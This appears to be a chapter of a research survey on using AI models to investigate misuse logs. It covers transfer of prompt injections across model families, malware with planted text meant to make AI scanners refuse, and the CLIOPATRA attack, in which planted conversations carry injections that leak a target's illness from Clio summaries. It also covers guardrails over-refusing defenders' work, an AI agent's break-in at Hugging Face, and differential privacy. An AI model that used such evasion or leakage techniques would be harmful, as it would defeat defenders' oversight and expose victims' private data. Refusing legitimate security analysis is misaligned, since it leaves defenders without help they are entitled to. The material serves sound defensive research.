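|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22–36% | Under 2% on three models, up to 7.7% on a fourth |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 43–45% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 22–73% |

The first row is weaker evidence of a family effect than it appears, because the low rates on the unrelated models may also reflect stronger defences. Those models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5, at least, was also much harder to attack directly. In the last row, the Qwen2.5 model was so vulnerable that the attacks worked on it 73% of the time, compared with 37% on the model used to develop them.

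In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a Qwen model were tested on a representative set of targets. They worked best on another Qwen model but still succeeded 21% to 36% of the time on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied text that makes models produce extremely long answers. The text transferred poorly between Llama models but well between models fine-tuned on the same data, so shared training data may matter more for transfer than a shared family name.

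In misuse investigations, the investigating model is often newer than the abused one. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on earlier versions of a family, such as Grok-2, often worked on later versions with little change. The researchers observed this informally and did not measure the rate systematically.

#### Robustness as an alternative explanation

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons with recent models. The researchers used a public competition to collect about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through material the models were reading. They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

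Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus at least 12% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4. This gap could be a family effect, but attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same family, worked on Opus at most 10% of the time. Sonnet was more robust than Haiku, so the attacks that beat Sonnet may have been stronger.

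A model's robustness clearly affected whether attacks transferred across families. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, regardless of which company made it. None of the attacks that had beaten a large Qwen model worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly found that attacks that had beaten GPT-5 succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), found that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses, but it did not separate the effect of family from that of robustness.

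In most of these experiments, the goal was to make a model take an action or produce forbidden content. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) is closer to log review, because it studied text planted in scientific papers to influence AI reviewers. Text developed on GPT-5, which was harder to sway than DeepSeek, raised GPT-5's review scores by 2.23 points, DeepSeek's by 2.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19. Text developed on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15.

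Family-specific writing styles may not matter much either. The reasoning-style text that Ye and colleagues studied also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three other developers. They observed that several families reason in similar styles, so an unrelated investigating model might be just as likely to mistake such text for its own reasoning.

None of these studies settles how much a shared family adds to the risk in a misuse investigation. A direct test would use logs containing text that had worked on an abused model. It would give them to investigating models of similar robustness, some from the same family and some from other families, and measure how often each one wrongly judged the misuse harmless.

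The existing results suggest that using the abused model itself as the investigator is risky, because at least half of the attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model in the competition worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on that model. A small, cheap model may also be a poor choice for reading the logs of a more robust one, even if it comes from another company. A newer, more robust model from the same family as the abused one could be safer than either.

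## When the adversary's text makes the investigating model refuse

An adversary can also hide misuse by putting text in the log that makes the investigating model refuse. The adversary does not need to convince the model that the misuse is harmless, because a refusal leaves the investigator with no analysis. A model that is good at ignoring planted instructions can still fail in this way, because text can trigger a refusal without the model obeying any instruction.

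A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate guardrail. The model is trained to decline certain requests and may mistake an investigator's question for one of them. The guardrail can block an answer that the model was able to give. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes this happening in tests at the security company JFrog. The model had started to point out suspicious code and the text planted to stop it when the guardrail replaced its unfinished answer with a refusal.

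A person who gets a refusal in a chat can rephrase the question or read the log themselves. An automated pipeline needs a rule for this case, and if it counts "no answer" as "nothing found", every refusal on a malicious log becomes missed misuse. Suppose the model refuses to analyse a share r of the malicious logs and catches a share c of the rest. The share of all malicious logs that the pipeline catches is then

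(1 − r) × c

If the model refuses to analyse 20% of the logs that contain misuse (r = 0.2) and catches the misuse in 95% of the rest (c = 0.95), the pipeline catches 76% overall. A company that measured accuracy only on the logs the model analysed would still get 95%.

### The June 2026 malware wave

In June 2026 a wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, a type of malware that copies itself, spread through npm and PyPI, two public collections of code that programmers install and reuse. SecurityWeek reported 471 malicious artifacts across the affected packages, a count that covers the whole wave, including files without planted text.

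At least one version of the spyware began with a long comment on forbidden subjects, including nuclear and biological weapons (Schneier, 2026, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*). A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the text did not affect the spyware. But a language model inspecting the file reads the comment along with the code.

The code was easy to suspect because a large scrambled block decoded itself and ran as soon as someone installed the package. A model can flag this behaviour even if it cannot decode the block. Cohen argues that the attacker therefore tried to keep the model from reaching a verdict rather than to get a favourable one.

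JFrog gave the same file to several models using chatbots, APIs (which let other software call a model), Claude Code and a local machine. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini's API blocked it too, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

This was a small test with one file. Cohen cautions that the results reflect particular apps and settings at the time and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The two Gemini results suggest that the guardrail in use matters more than the model's name.

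The trick soon appeared elsewhere. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that delivers further malware, and one of its comments contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window before it reached the malicious code. That would also prevent a full analysis, but without involving a guardrail.

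### What a shared guardrail adds

Refusal is the clearest effect of using models from the same family. If several models have the same guardrail, text that triggers it can stop them all, so replacing the investigating model with a better one that has the same guardrail would not help. By contrast, text that misleads one model may not mislead a related one, because models differ in robustness.

In an informal test described in *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026), a blogger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to work on a post about the trick, and Claude's safeguards stopped both. The test is weak evidence because it covered only two models and one page, but the result is consistent with a shared guardrail.

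Some triggers may work on only one model family. SentinelLABS's report on the Gaslight malware mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code containing a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it, but does not say whether the string worked. A passage about weapons might trigger many companies' guardrails, whereas a string aimed at one company's product might stop that company's models but not others.

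Adversaries can also test a refusal trigger more easily than they can test text designed to change a verdict. They can paste the trigger into a public chatbot and see whether it refuses, without having to guess the investigator's instructions or what counts as a harmless summary.

In a misuse log, however, a trigger that would stop the investigating model would also stop the abused model, because the two share a guardrail, and the adversary needs the abused model for the attack. The adversary could avoid this problem by getting the model's help first and sending the trigger as the last message. The abused model refuses that message, but the company stores it, and an investigating model that later reads the whole conversation may refuse as well. This is risky for the adversary because the company may also have a record that its guardrail blocked a message about weapons. No published test has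 used this tactic on a misuse log.

### Refusals without a trick

A guardrail may block the analysis of a misuse log even if nobody intended it to, because these logs are full of subjects that guardrails restrict. A log of an attack contains malicious commands and stolen passwords, and a log of someone seeking a biological weapon contains questions about biological weapons.

In July 2026, an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the record with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

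The attacking models turned out to be OpenAI's. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. An investigating model from a different family can therefore be just as unhelpful if its guardrail is strict, so the choice of model has to take the guardrail into account.

Older models also refused defenders' requests that contained no planted text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defended computer networks against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. They refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. These figures include vague answers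 without usable detail. In an investigation, such answers could be worse than open refusals, because a pipeline might store them as ordinary summaries.

The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis but none of those for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues attribute the zero to log analysis requests being worded little like attacks. The log of a misused model can consist largely of attack-like wording, so a model asked to analyze it may still refuse.

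Explaining the purpose of a request didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. This may be because attackers also claim to be authorized, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Starting every prompt with "I am a security analyst" may therefore make refusals more likely, at least with models of that generation.

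### Different safeguards for defenders

An AI company can avoid many of these refusals by running its investigating model with different safeguards from those on its public models. Bianco (2026) notes in *The safety penalty* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test for which OpenAI had removed their guardrails. A company could presumably do the same for an investigation, with tight limits on what the model can reach. The published accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's investigations do not describe the safeguards on the models their investigators use.

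Outside analysts depend on the access that OpenAI and Anthropic give them. In 2026 both companies expanded programs that relax safeguards for verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a move from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out the main terms of its program, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does the same for Claude.

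| Offer in 2026 | What it gives defenders | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, from February | Fewer interruptions on security work that attackers could also misuse | Identity check |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April | A version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs | Highest access tiers, and possible limits on use without data retention |
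| Anthropic's Defense Access, in its October terms | Fewer blocks on incident response and malware analysis | Identity check, security controls and, in most cases, data retention |

In May, OpenAI began releasing a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In August, it announced that it would put its cyber models into other security companies' products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). That could let some analysts avoid relying on a general chatbot.

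GPT-5.4-Cyber has had additional training, so the model itself refuses less, while Anthropic's program offers "reduced blocking classifiers", which are part of the guardrail. In both cases a defender can stay with the same model family and face fewer refusals, because safeguards can differ within a family.

Anthropic's program has an important gap for the June malware because it adjusts only the cyber safeguards. Safeguards for other domains, such as biology, still apply in every tier, so an analyst with Defense Access might get help with the malicious code but then be blocked because of a comment about biological weapons in the same file. The program covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but does not list Haiku, the class that read conversations for the original Clio. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted work refused.

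Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is slow during a break-in, so an analyst should apply before an incident. A security firm needs separate approval to use the program for its clients. Data retention helps Anthropic detect abuse of the relaxed safeguards, but it may be unacceptable to an organization whose logs contain victims' records.

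### What to do with a refusal

The simplest remedy is a third possible result. A log should count as malicious, harmless or unresolved, and a refusal should always make it unresolved. Cohen recommends sending such a file to conventional analysis tools, a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs) or a person. If a second method catches a share b of the malicious logs that the model refused, the overall catch rate becomes

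(1 − r) × c + r × b

With r at 0.2 and c at 0.95, as before, a second method that catches 80% would raise the total from 76% to 92%.

Following up on refusals means taking another look at many harmless conversations. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are malicious, and a guardrail blocks the analysis of 20% of these and 0.5% of the rest. This would leave about 5,020 unresolved conversations, of which 20 are malicious. At three minutes each, people would need around 250 hours to read them. That is too much for routine screening of millions of conversations, but an investigation of a few suspicious accounts would produce far fewer refusals, and people could read all of them.

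Programs that don't interpret language can take over some of the work. Conventional detection rules still worked on the June malware, according to a technical description quoted by Schneier. In JFrog's case, one warning sign was that a package ran a program when someone installed it, though it supposedly held only type definitions, which describe data and do nothing. In a conversation log, programs could still check the times, accounts and tool calls, but not what a person meant.

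A second model with different safeguards can interpret the text. Hugging Face advises defenders to test such a model in advance and have it ready on their own machines. Hosting models is the company's business, and Bianco points out that most organizations could not have switched so quickly. Even for Hugging Face, the switch delayed the response. Bianco recommends tracking how often a model refuses. A sudden rise could mean that the provider has changed its guardrail or that adversaries have found a new trigger.

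Cohen also recommends marking the log as untrusted data, which helps against planted instructions but may do little to prevent refusals. According to Cohen, a guardrail examines the whole input, and a trigger at the end of a file can block the analysis just as well as one at the start. Splitting the log into parts might confine the refusal to the part containing the trigger and would show a reviewer where to look. Nobody has tested this on misuse logs, and splitting could hide connections between the parts.

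The planted text is also useful evidence. Fetterman examined 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The most effective techniques, which included false reassurance as well as attempts to stop the analysis, influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. But a model can react only to text it can read, so defenders can always search for that text. Fetterman found one such comment copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four actors, and a plain text search would find every copy. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats a guardrail's reaction as a possible sign of a software flaw that defenders should examine.

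In a misuse log, planted text is strong evidence only if the user put it there deliberately. Someone who asks a model to explain a suspicious package may paste in the attacker's comment without noticing it. The blogger who tested Claude suggested that writers might add similar passages to their web pages to discourage AI systems from using their work. A request to summarize such a page could then put a trigger in an innocent user's log. A reviewer needs to find out where the text came from before treating it as a reason to ban the account.

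## What happens to private data

A reviewer who wants to know where a suspicious passage came from has to open the conversation and will see anything private the user typed or uploaded. A company that only wants to know how people use its model doesn't need to read any particular person's conversation. Anthropic uses Clio for both kinds of work, but with different privacy rules.

### Studying many users and investigating one account

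According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff who study usage patterns see broad summaries and cannot access raw conversations. Safety investigations use a different version of Clio, and a small number of authorized staff can link its results to individual accounts.

The difference follows from the purpose. A study of how people use Claude for legal advice loses little if the users are anonymous, but misuse investigators need to identify an account to ban it.

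Research can still lead to an investigation, because when a study reveals a category of misuse, Anthropic gives the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The team learns that people are seeking help with a prohibited activity, but would need another search to identify them.

### Whose data a misuse log contains

The log of a suspected account contains the suspect's own data, including conversations unrelated to the suspected misuse. If the suspicion is mistaken, all of that data belongs to an innocent person. For example, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers who had given Claude résumés full of personal details.

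An attacker's conversation logs may also contain other people's data. An attacker can paste in stolen records, such as the national identity records in the North African case, and ask a model to sort them. The people in those records may never have used the model, and they can't delete the conversation because it belongs to the attacker's account. When an attacker uses a customer's stolen credentials, the log may also include that customer's ordinary work alongside the attack.

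An investigating model can copy private details into its summaries and translations. A company that deletes the original log must also find and delete those copies.

### How long companies keep logs and who reviews them

When a business user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic normally removes it from storage within 30 days. If Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the conversation as a violation, the company may keep it for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged conversations on consumer plans. A false flag can therefore keep an innocent person's conversation in storage much longer. A score may also outlast the conversation by years, and nobody can check whether the score was correct once the conversation is gone.

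OpenAI monitors its services with both automated systems and human reviewers, Gizmodo has reported. Some business customers have stricter terms called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. This protects confidential work but makes some misuse harder to detect. In the GTG-1002 attack, for instance, the separate tasks looked legitimate until someone considered them together.

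Anthropic introduced a minimum retention period with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from the Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, and automated safety systems check them. It then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer.

Many regulated businesses found this difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns across sessions and accounts and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

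Sending warnings to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials or an employee is misusing the model. It would be less useful if the customer itself were the attacker, because the warnings would go to the people under suspicion.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* instead previews Private Safety Processing, a system designed to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero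 data retention. When OpenAI announced the system in August 2026, it had not published the technical details, so outsiders could not assess the design.

Under either approach, the provider's staff may see only a warning and have no log to read. They would then find it harder to notice an error by the automated system.

### Extracting one person's illness from group summaries

Clio's research setting is supposed to prevent anyone from learning about a particular user. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could get around this protection by planting conversations. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system.

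In each test, the researchers added one invented medical conversation to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The invented conversation mentioned a person's age, gender, symptoms and a past or existing illness. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the illness from a list of possible illnesses.

The attacker planted conversations that contained the known details, so that Clio would be likely to group them with the target's conversation. The planted conversations also contained prompt injections meant to survive the first summary and then make the model that described the group include the target's illness. The attacker planted one conversation fewer than the minimum group size, so the group would be just large enough for Clio to describe if the target's conversation joined it. Otherwise, Clio would normally drop the group.

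The researchers repeated the test with 100 invented conversations and models from four families. The table shows the results when the attacker answered only if a summary appeared to reveal the illness. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the illness correctly in the same cases without seeing the summaries.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Target joined the planted group | Attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct | Correct guesses without summaries |
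|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Llama | 52% | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The attack succeeded most often with the Qwen version, at about 65%. The Claude version is closer to the real Clio, although it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. With that version, the attacker could confidently identify the illness in 17% of cases, and was right every time. A more elaborate attack, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all the summaries and guessed when they were unclear, succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing without the summaries.

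The leak began with the first summaries. Claude 3 Haiku had instructions to leave out personally identifiable information, but it still included the illness in 49% of its summaries, the person's gender in 53% and their age in 22%.

#### Larger datasets and other secrets

The attack succeeded much less often with more conversations, because the planted ones were less likely to be grouped with the target. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version revealed the illness in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The answers were still always correct, so even when the average risk was low, an attacker could learn a few people's illnesses with near certainty.

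Planting more conversations doesn't necessarily help. With 1,000 planted conversations among 100,000 real ones, 9% of targets' conversations joined the planted group in the Claude version. But the model that described the group read a sample of only 50 conversations, so a target's conversation in that group had about a 5% chance of being read. The model would therefore see the target's conversation less than 0.5% of the time.

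Annamalai and colleagues also adapted the attack to steal API keys from invented programming conversations. It succeeded in 56 of 100 cases with the Claude models. The invented users had asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to survive the first summary. The result still matters for misuse logs, which often contain stolen credentials.

An outsider can benefit from this attack only if they see the summaries. In a safety investigation, the results normally stay with a few employees who are already allowed to read the conversations. The risk arises when the company publishes its findings or shares them with partners. Staff need to check model-written summaries for details about victims and other users before that happens.

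### Why the privacy check missed the leaks

In Clio's final privacy check, a model rates each group description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (contains only general information), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2. Annamalai and colleagues ran this check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted the illness. The check passed all of them and gave 57.7% a 5, even though the attacker had not tried to disguise the leaks.

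The model's stated reasons for its ratings were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, that age and gender are common information, and that the illnesses and symptoms were generic. Each detail applies to many people, but the attacker already knew enough to recognize the target from the combination.

The instructions made this mistake more likely. They emphasize names, places and other explicit identifiers, and one of their examples gives the top rating to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts. A description that fits only a few thousand people can also pass. The model may therefore have approved a serious leak while following its instructions correctly.

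#### Did using one model family contribute?

The experiment is a limited test of whether a shared family made the check less effective. Each version of Clio used models from one family to summarize conversations and describe the groups. The researchers then checked the descriptions twice, once with a model from that family and once with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama versions produced 137 of the 163 descriptions, and for those Claude was checking another family's work. Neither Claude nor the same-family models flagged any of these 137.

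The failure therefore doesn't appear to depend on the models sharing a family. The instructions are a more likely explanation, since every model used the same ones. But because neither check caught anything, the comparison could not reveal a small effect of sharing a family. With better instructions, both models might catch some leaks, and one might catch more than the other.

Annamalai and colleagues did not test a system that used one model family for the first summaries and another for the group descriptions. Such a system might be harder to attack, because the planted text would have to influence models from both families. The researchers wrote different text for each family and left for future work the question of how well text written for one family works on another.

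The attack leaked private data less often on the Claude version of Clio than on the Qwen version, perhaps partly because Clio's prompts were designed for Claude. A company that replaces Claude with an unrelated model may therefore also need to rewrite the prompts.

### Anthropic's audit and the researchers' reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to Clio.

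In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a privacy audit by the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to examine the group descriptions from the three outside research projects that had used Insights, formerly called Clio. Anthropic gave the lab $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if needed. The lab could not identify any users or otherwise violate Anthropic's privacy threat model, a document that defines which attacks the system should resist.

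Anthropic linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from that software. The link revealed nothing about an identifiable person, so Anthropic did not count it as a violation. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

#### What the threat model covers

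Anthropic's threat model assumes a competent attacker who knows how Insights works, has access to the most capable AI models and can search anything publicly available. The attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to their use of Claude or reveals a sensitive fact about them. Exposing a small group or an organization's confidential activity also counts. Narrowing the possibilities to a short list of people is enough, because that can also cause harm.

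Under the threat model, planted conversations are possible but impractical. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected, form a large enough group and pass automated and human review. In the 2026 projects, staff read every group description before sharing it.

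Random sampling makes it much harder to attack a particular person. If Anthropic selects one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 49,000. The target's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of selection, however many the attacker submitted.

#### The researchers' objections

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack. Giving outside researchers access creates a new danger because a dishonest researcher, or someone they know, could use knowledge of the study's design to plant conversations. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to submit enough conversations, potentially millions. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own misuse reports as evidence that attackers can submit that many. They also argue that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than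 the one that currently seems most practical.

Anthropic's threat model covers a dishonest researcher who tries to misuse the design of a study, but not one who also plants conversations. This gap could matter because partners knew a study was planned while users were having the conversations that were studied, even if they did not know the exact dates. The partnerships began in February 2026, and the conversations came from April and May.

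In its audit, the lab looked for private information in finished descriptions, so it could not test what would have happened if someone had planted conversations beforehand. Annamalai and colleagues tested planted conversations, but on a much smaller copy of the system without human reviewers. Their experiment used at most 100,000 conversations, while the projects each used samples of about 250,000. A test on the live system, with planted conversations and invented targets, would give better evidence of the real risk.

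### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend partly on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the published results, usually by capping each record's contribution and adding random noise.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. A randomized system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

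Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When δ is zero, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.04 if ε is 0.04, or about 148 if ε is 5. The δ term is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

The guarantee applies whatever the other conversations contain. Even if an attacker plants thousands of them, the published results won't depend much on whether the target's conversation is present.

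#### How URANIA works

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a Google system that applies this idea to chatbot conversations. Like Clio, it summarizes conversations and groups the summaries by meaning. It adds noise when choosing the group centres and when counting the conversations in each group, then drops groups whose noisy count is too small.

A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. URANIA counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the group description from those keywords, without seeing any conversations or summaries.

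For a given keyword list, the total ε is the sum of the values for the three noisy steps:

ε = ε(centres) + ε(group sizes) + ε(keywords)

Prompt injection can't break URANIA's privacy guarantee. A planted instruction might make the first model choose the wrong keywords, but one conversation can still contribute only five keywords, and the model that writes the description never reads the instruction. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a practical advantage.

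URANIA protects each conversation separately, not everything a user has written. Someone who has ten conversations about the same illness gets weaker protection, because the limit for all ten together is based on 10ε instead of ε. Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations together to future work.

#### The cost in detail

Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on public chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio it preserved. Each total in the table is the sum of the two values that the researchers varied, plus 1 for group sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list.

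| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to 300 at the highest. The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio placed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list.

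A model that compared the summaries nevertheless chose the ones from URANIA in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that it mistook broad descriptions for comprehensive ones and that people would notice the missing detail.

URANIA's output is also of little use for answering specific questions. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIP* that an AI agent using it answered only 6% to 7% of set questions about WildChat correctly. Their own system, SHIP, reached 53% to 63% by sorting conversations into detailed categories and publishing an artificial table with similar statistics. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed for such questions. SHIP also did poorly at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation, and the order of events can be crucial in an attack.

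An analysis with strong privacy protection can still produce useful results if it has enough data, because a little noise hardly affects a group of thousands of conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used URANIA to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They found roughly 800 groups of conversations, on topics such as restaurant menus and floor plans.

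Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified version of URANIA with much weaker privacy. With ε at 25, the attacker answered correctly 48% of the time for the Claude version, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε at 50, the attacker answered correctly 65% of the time for the Claude version and 100% for the Qwen version. Differential privacy is therefore not enough if ε is too large.

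#### Why it cannot protect an investigation of one account

Differential privacy hides whether any one conversation is in the data, which an investigator may need to know. Suppose a differentially private tool raises an alarm 1% of the time when a given malicious conversation is absent. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, it can raise an alarm at most 2.7% of the time when that conversation is present. To detect the conversation 95% of the time, the tool would need an ε of at least ln(0.95 / 0.01), or about 4.6, which allows that one conversation to make an alarm 95 times as likely.

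Chen and colleagues limit their work to questions about whole datasets because they consider retrieving information from individual records inherently less compatible with privacy. A company could use URANIA to learn that phishing requests are increasing, but it would need another tool to find the people making them. Privacy in that investigation depends on limiting who can read the log, how long it is kept and where it is sent.

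### Privacy and the choice of a second model

A company could have a competitor's model check a log for misuse that its own model missed, but this would disclose the private data in the log. The benefit is uncertain because models from different families share many errors.

Anthropic's business customers said that when they add another company that handles sensitive data, they have to notify their own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules for storing and auditing the data. Some must also follow strict rules about who may see legally privileged material or reports on drug safety. If an AI company sent these customers' logs to one of its competitors, the customers could face similar obligations, and victims whose stolen records were in the logs would have no say in the transfer.

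The competitor might also keep the data. A misuse log is full of material that safety systems are designed to flag, so Anthropic could store a log sent to Claude for up to two years under its rules for violations. A zero data retention agreement would reduce this risk, but the competitor's computers would still process the log.

Removing private details first is only a partial solution. In the CLIOPATRA experiment, models often left sensitive details in their summaries despite instructions to protect privacy. If the company's own model shortens the log, it may also remove the evidence that the second model needs. The second model's findings would then depend on what the first model left in.

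If an unrelated open-weight model is capable enough, the company can run it on its own machines to read the full log without disclosing the log to a competitor. The company still has to restrict access to the machines and to the model's output, because the model's summaries can contain the same private data as the log.

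## How to check an investigation done by a model

A second reading by an unrelated model is one of several ways to check an investigation, and each of them misses some errors.

### A second reader

*From Prompt to Variable* (2026) illustrates what a check by a model from another family can add. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judge records that a model had extracted from companies' financial reports. They then had both models review afresh 60 records that Claude had accepted twice. Claude raised doubts about three of them, and GPT about 18. Nobody established which doubts were justified, and GPT may simply have been stricter.

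When two models review the same case, investigators can look more closely at the points where the models disagree. Agreement is less informative, because both models may make the same error. The company has to pay for both reviews and for the time people spend settling disagreements.

Some of the benefit of checking an investigation with a different model family may come from starting fresh rather than from changing families. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested model-based agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. In two of these designs, the model reviewed its own decision in the same conversation, which made the results worse. One kind of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected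 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it from a separate context, and a judge decides. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, although it used the same underlying model as the other designs. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. The test covered a single attack scenario, and two detection rules for web servers produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

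### Evidence that needs no reading

Request rates, data volumes, network addresses and payment details do not depend on a model's interpretation of a conversation. A planted instruction can't change the time of a request, and the time doesn't need translating. In the GTG-1002 case, such evidence helped Anthropic establish that the work was largely automated. It did not establish that the work was malicious, since a company testing its own network with AI agents could produce the same pattern.

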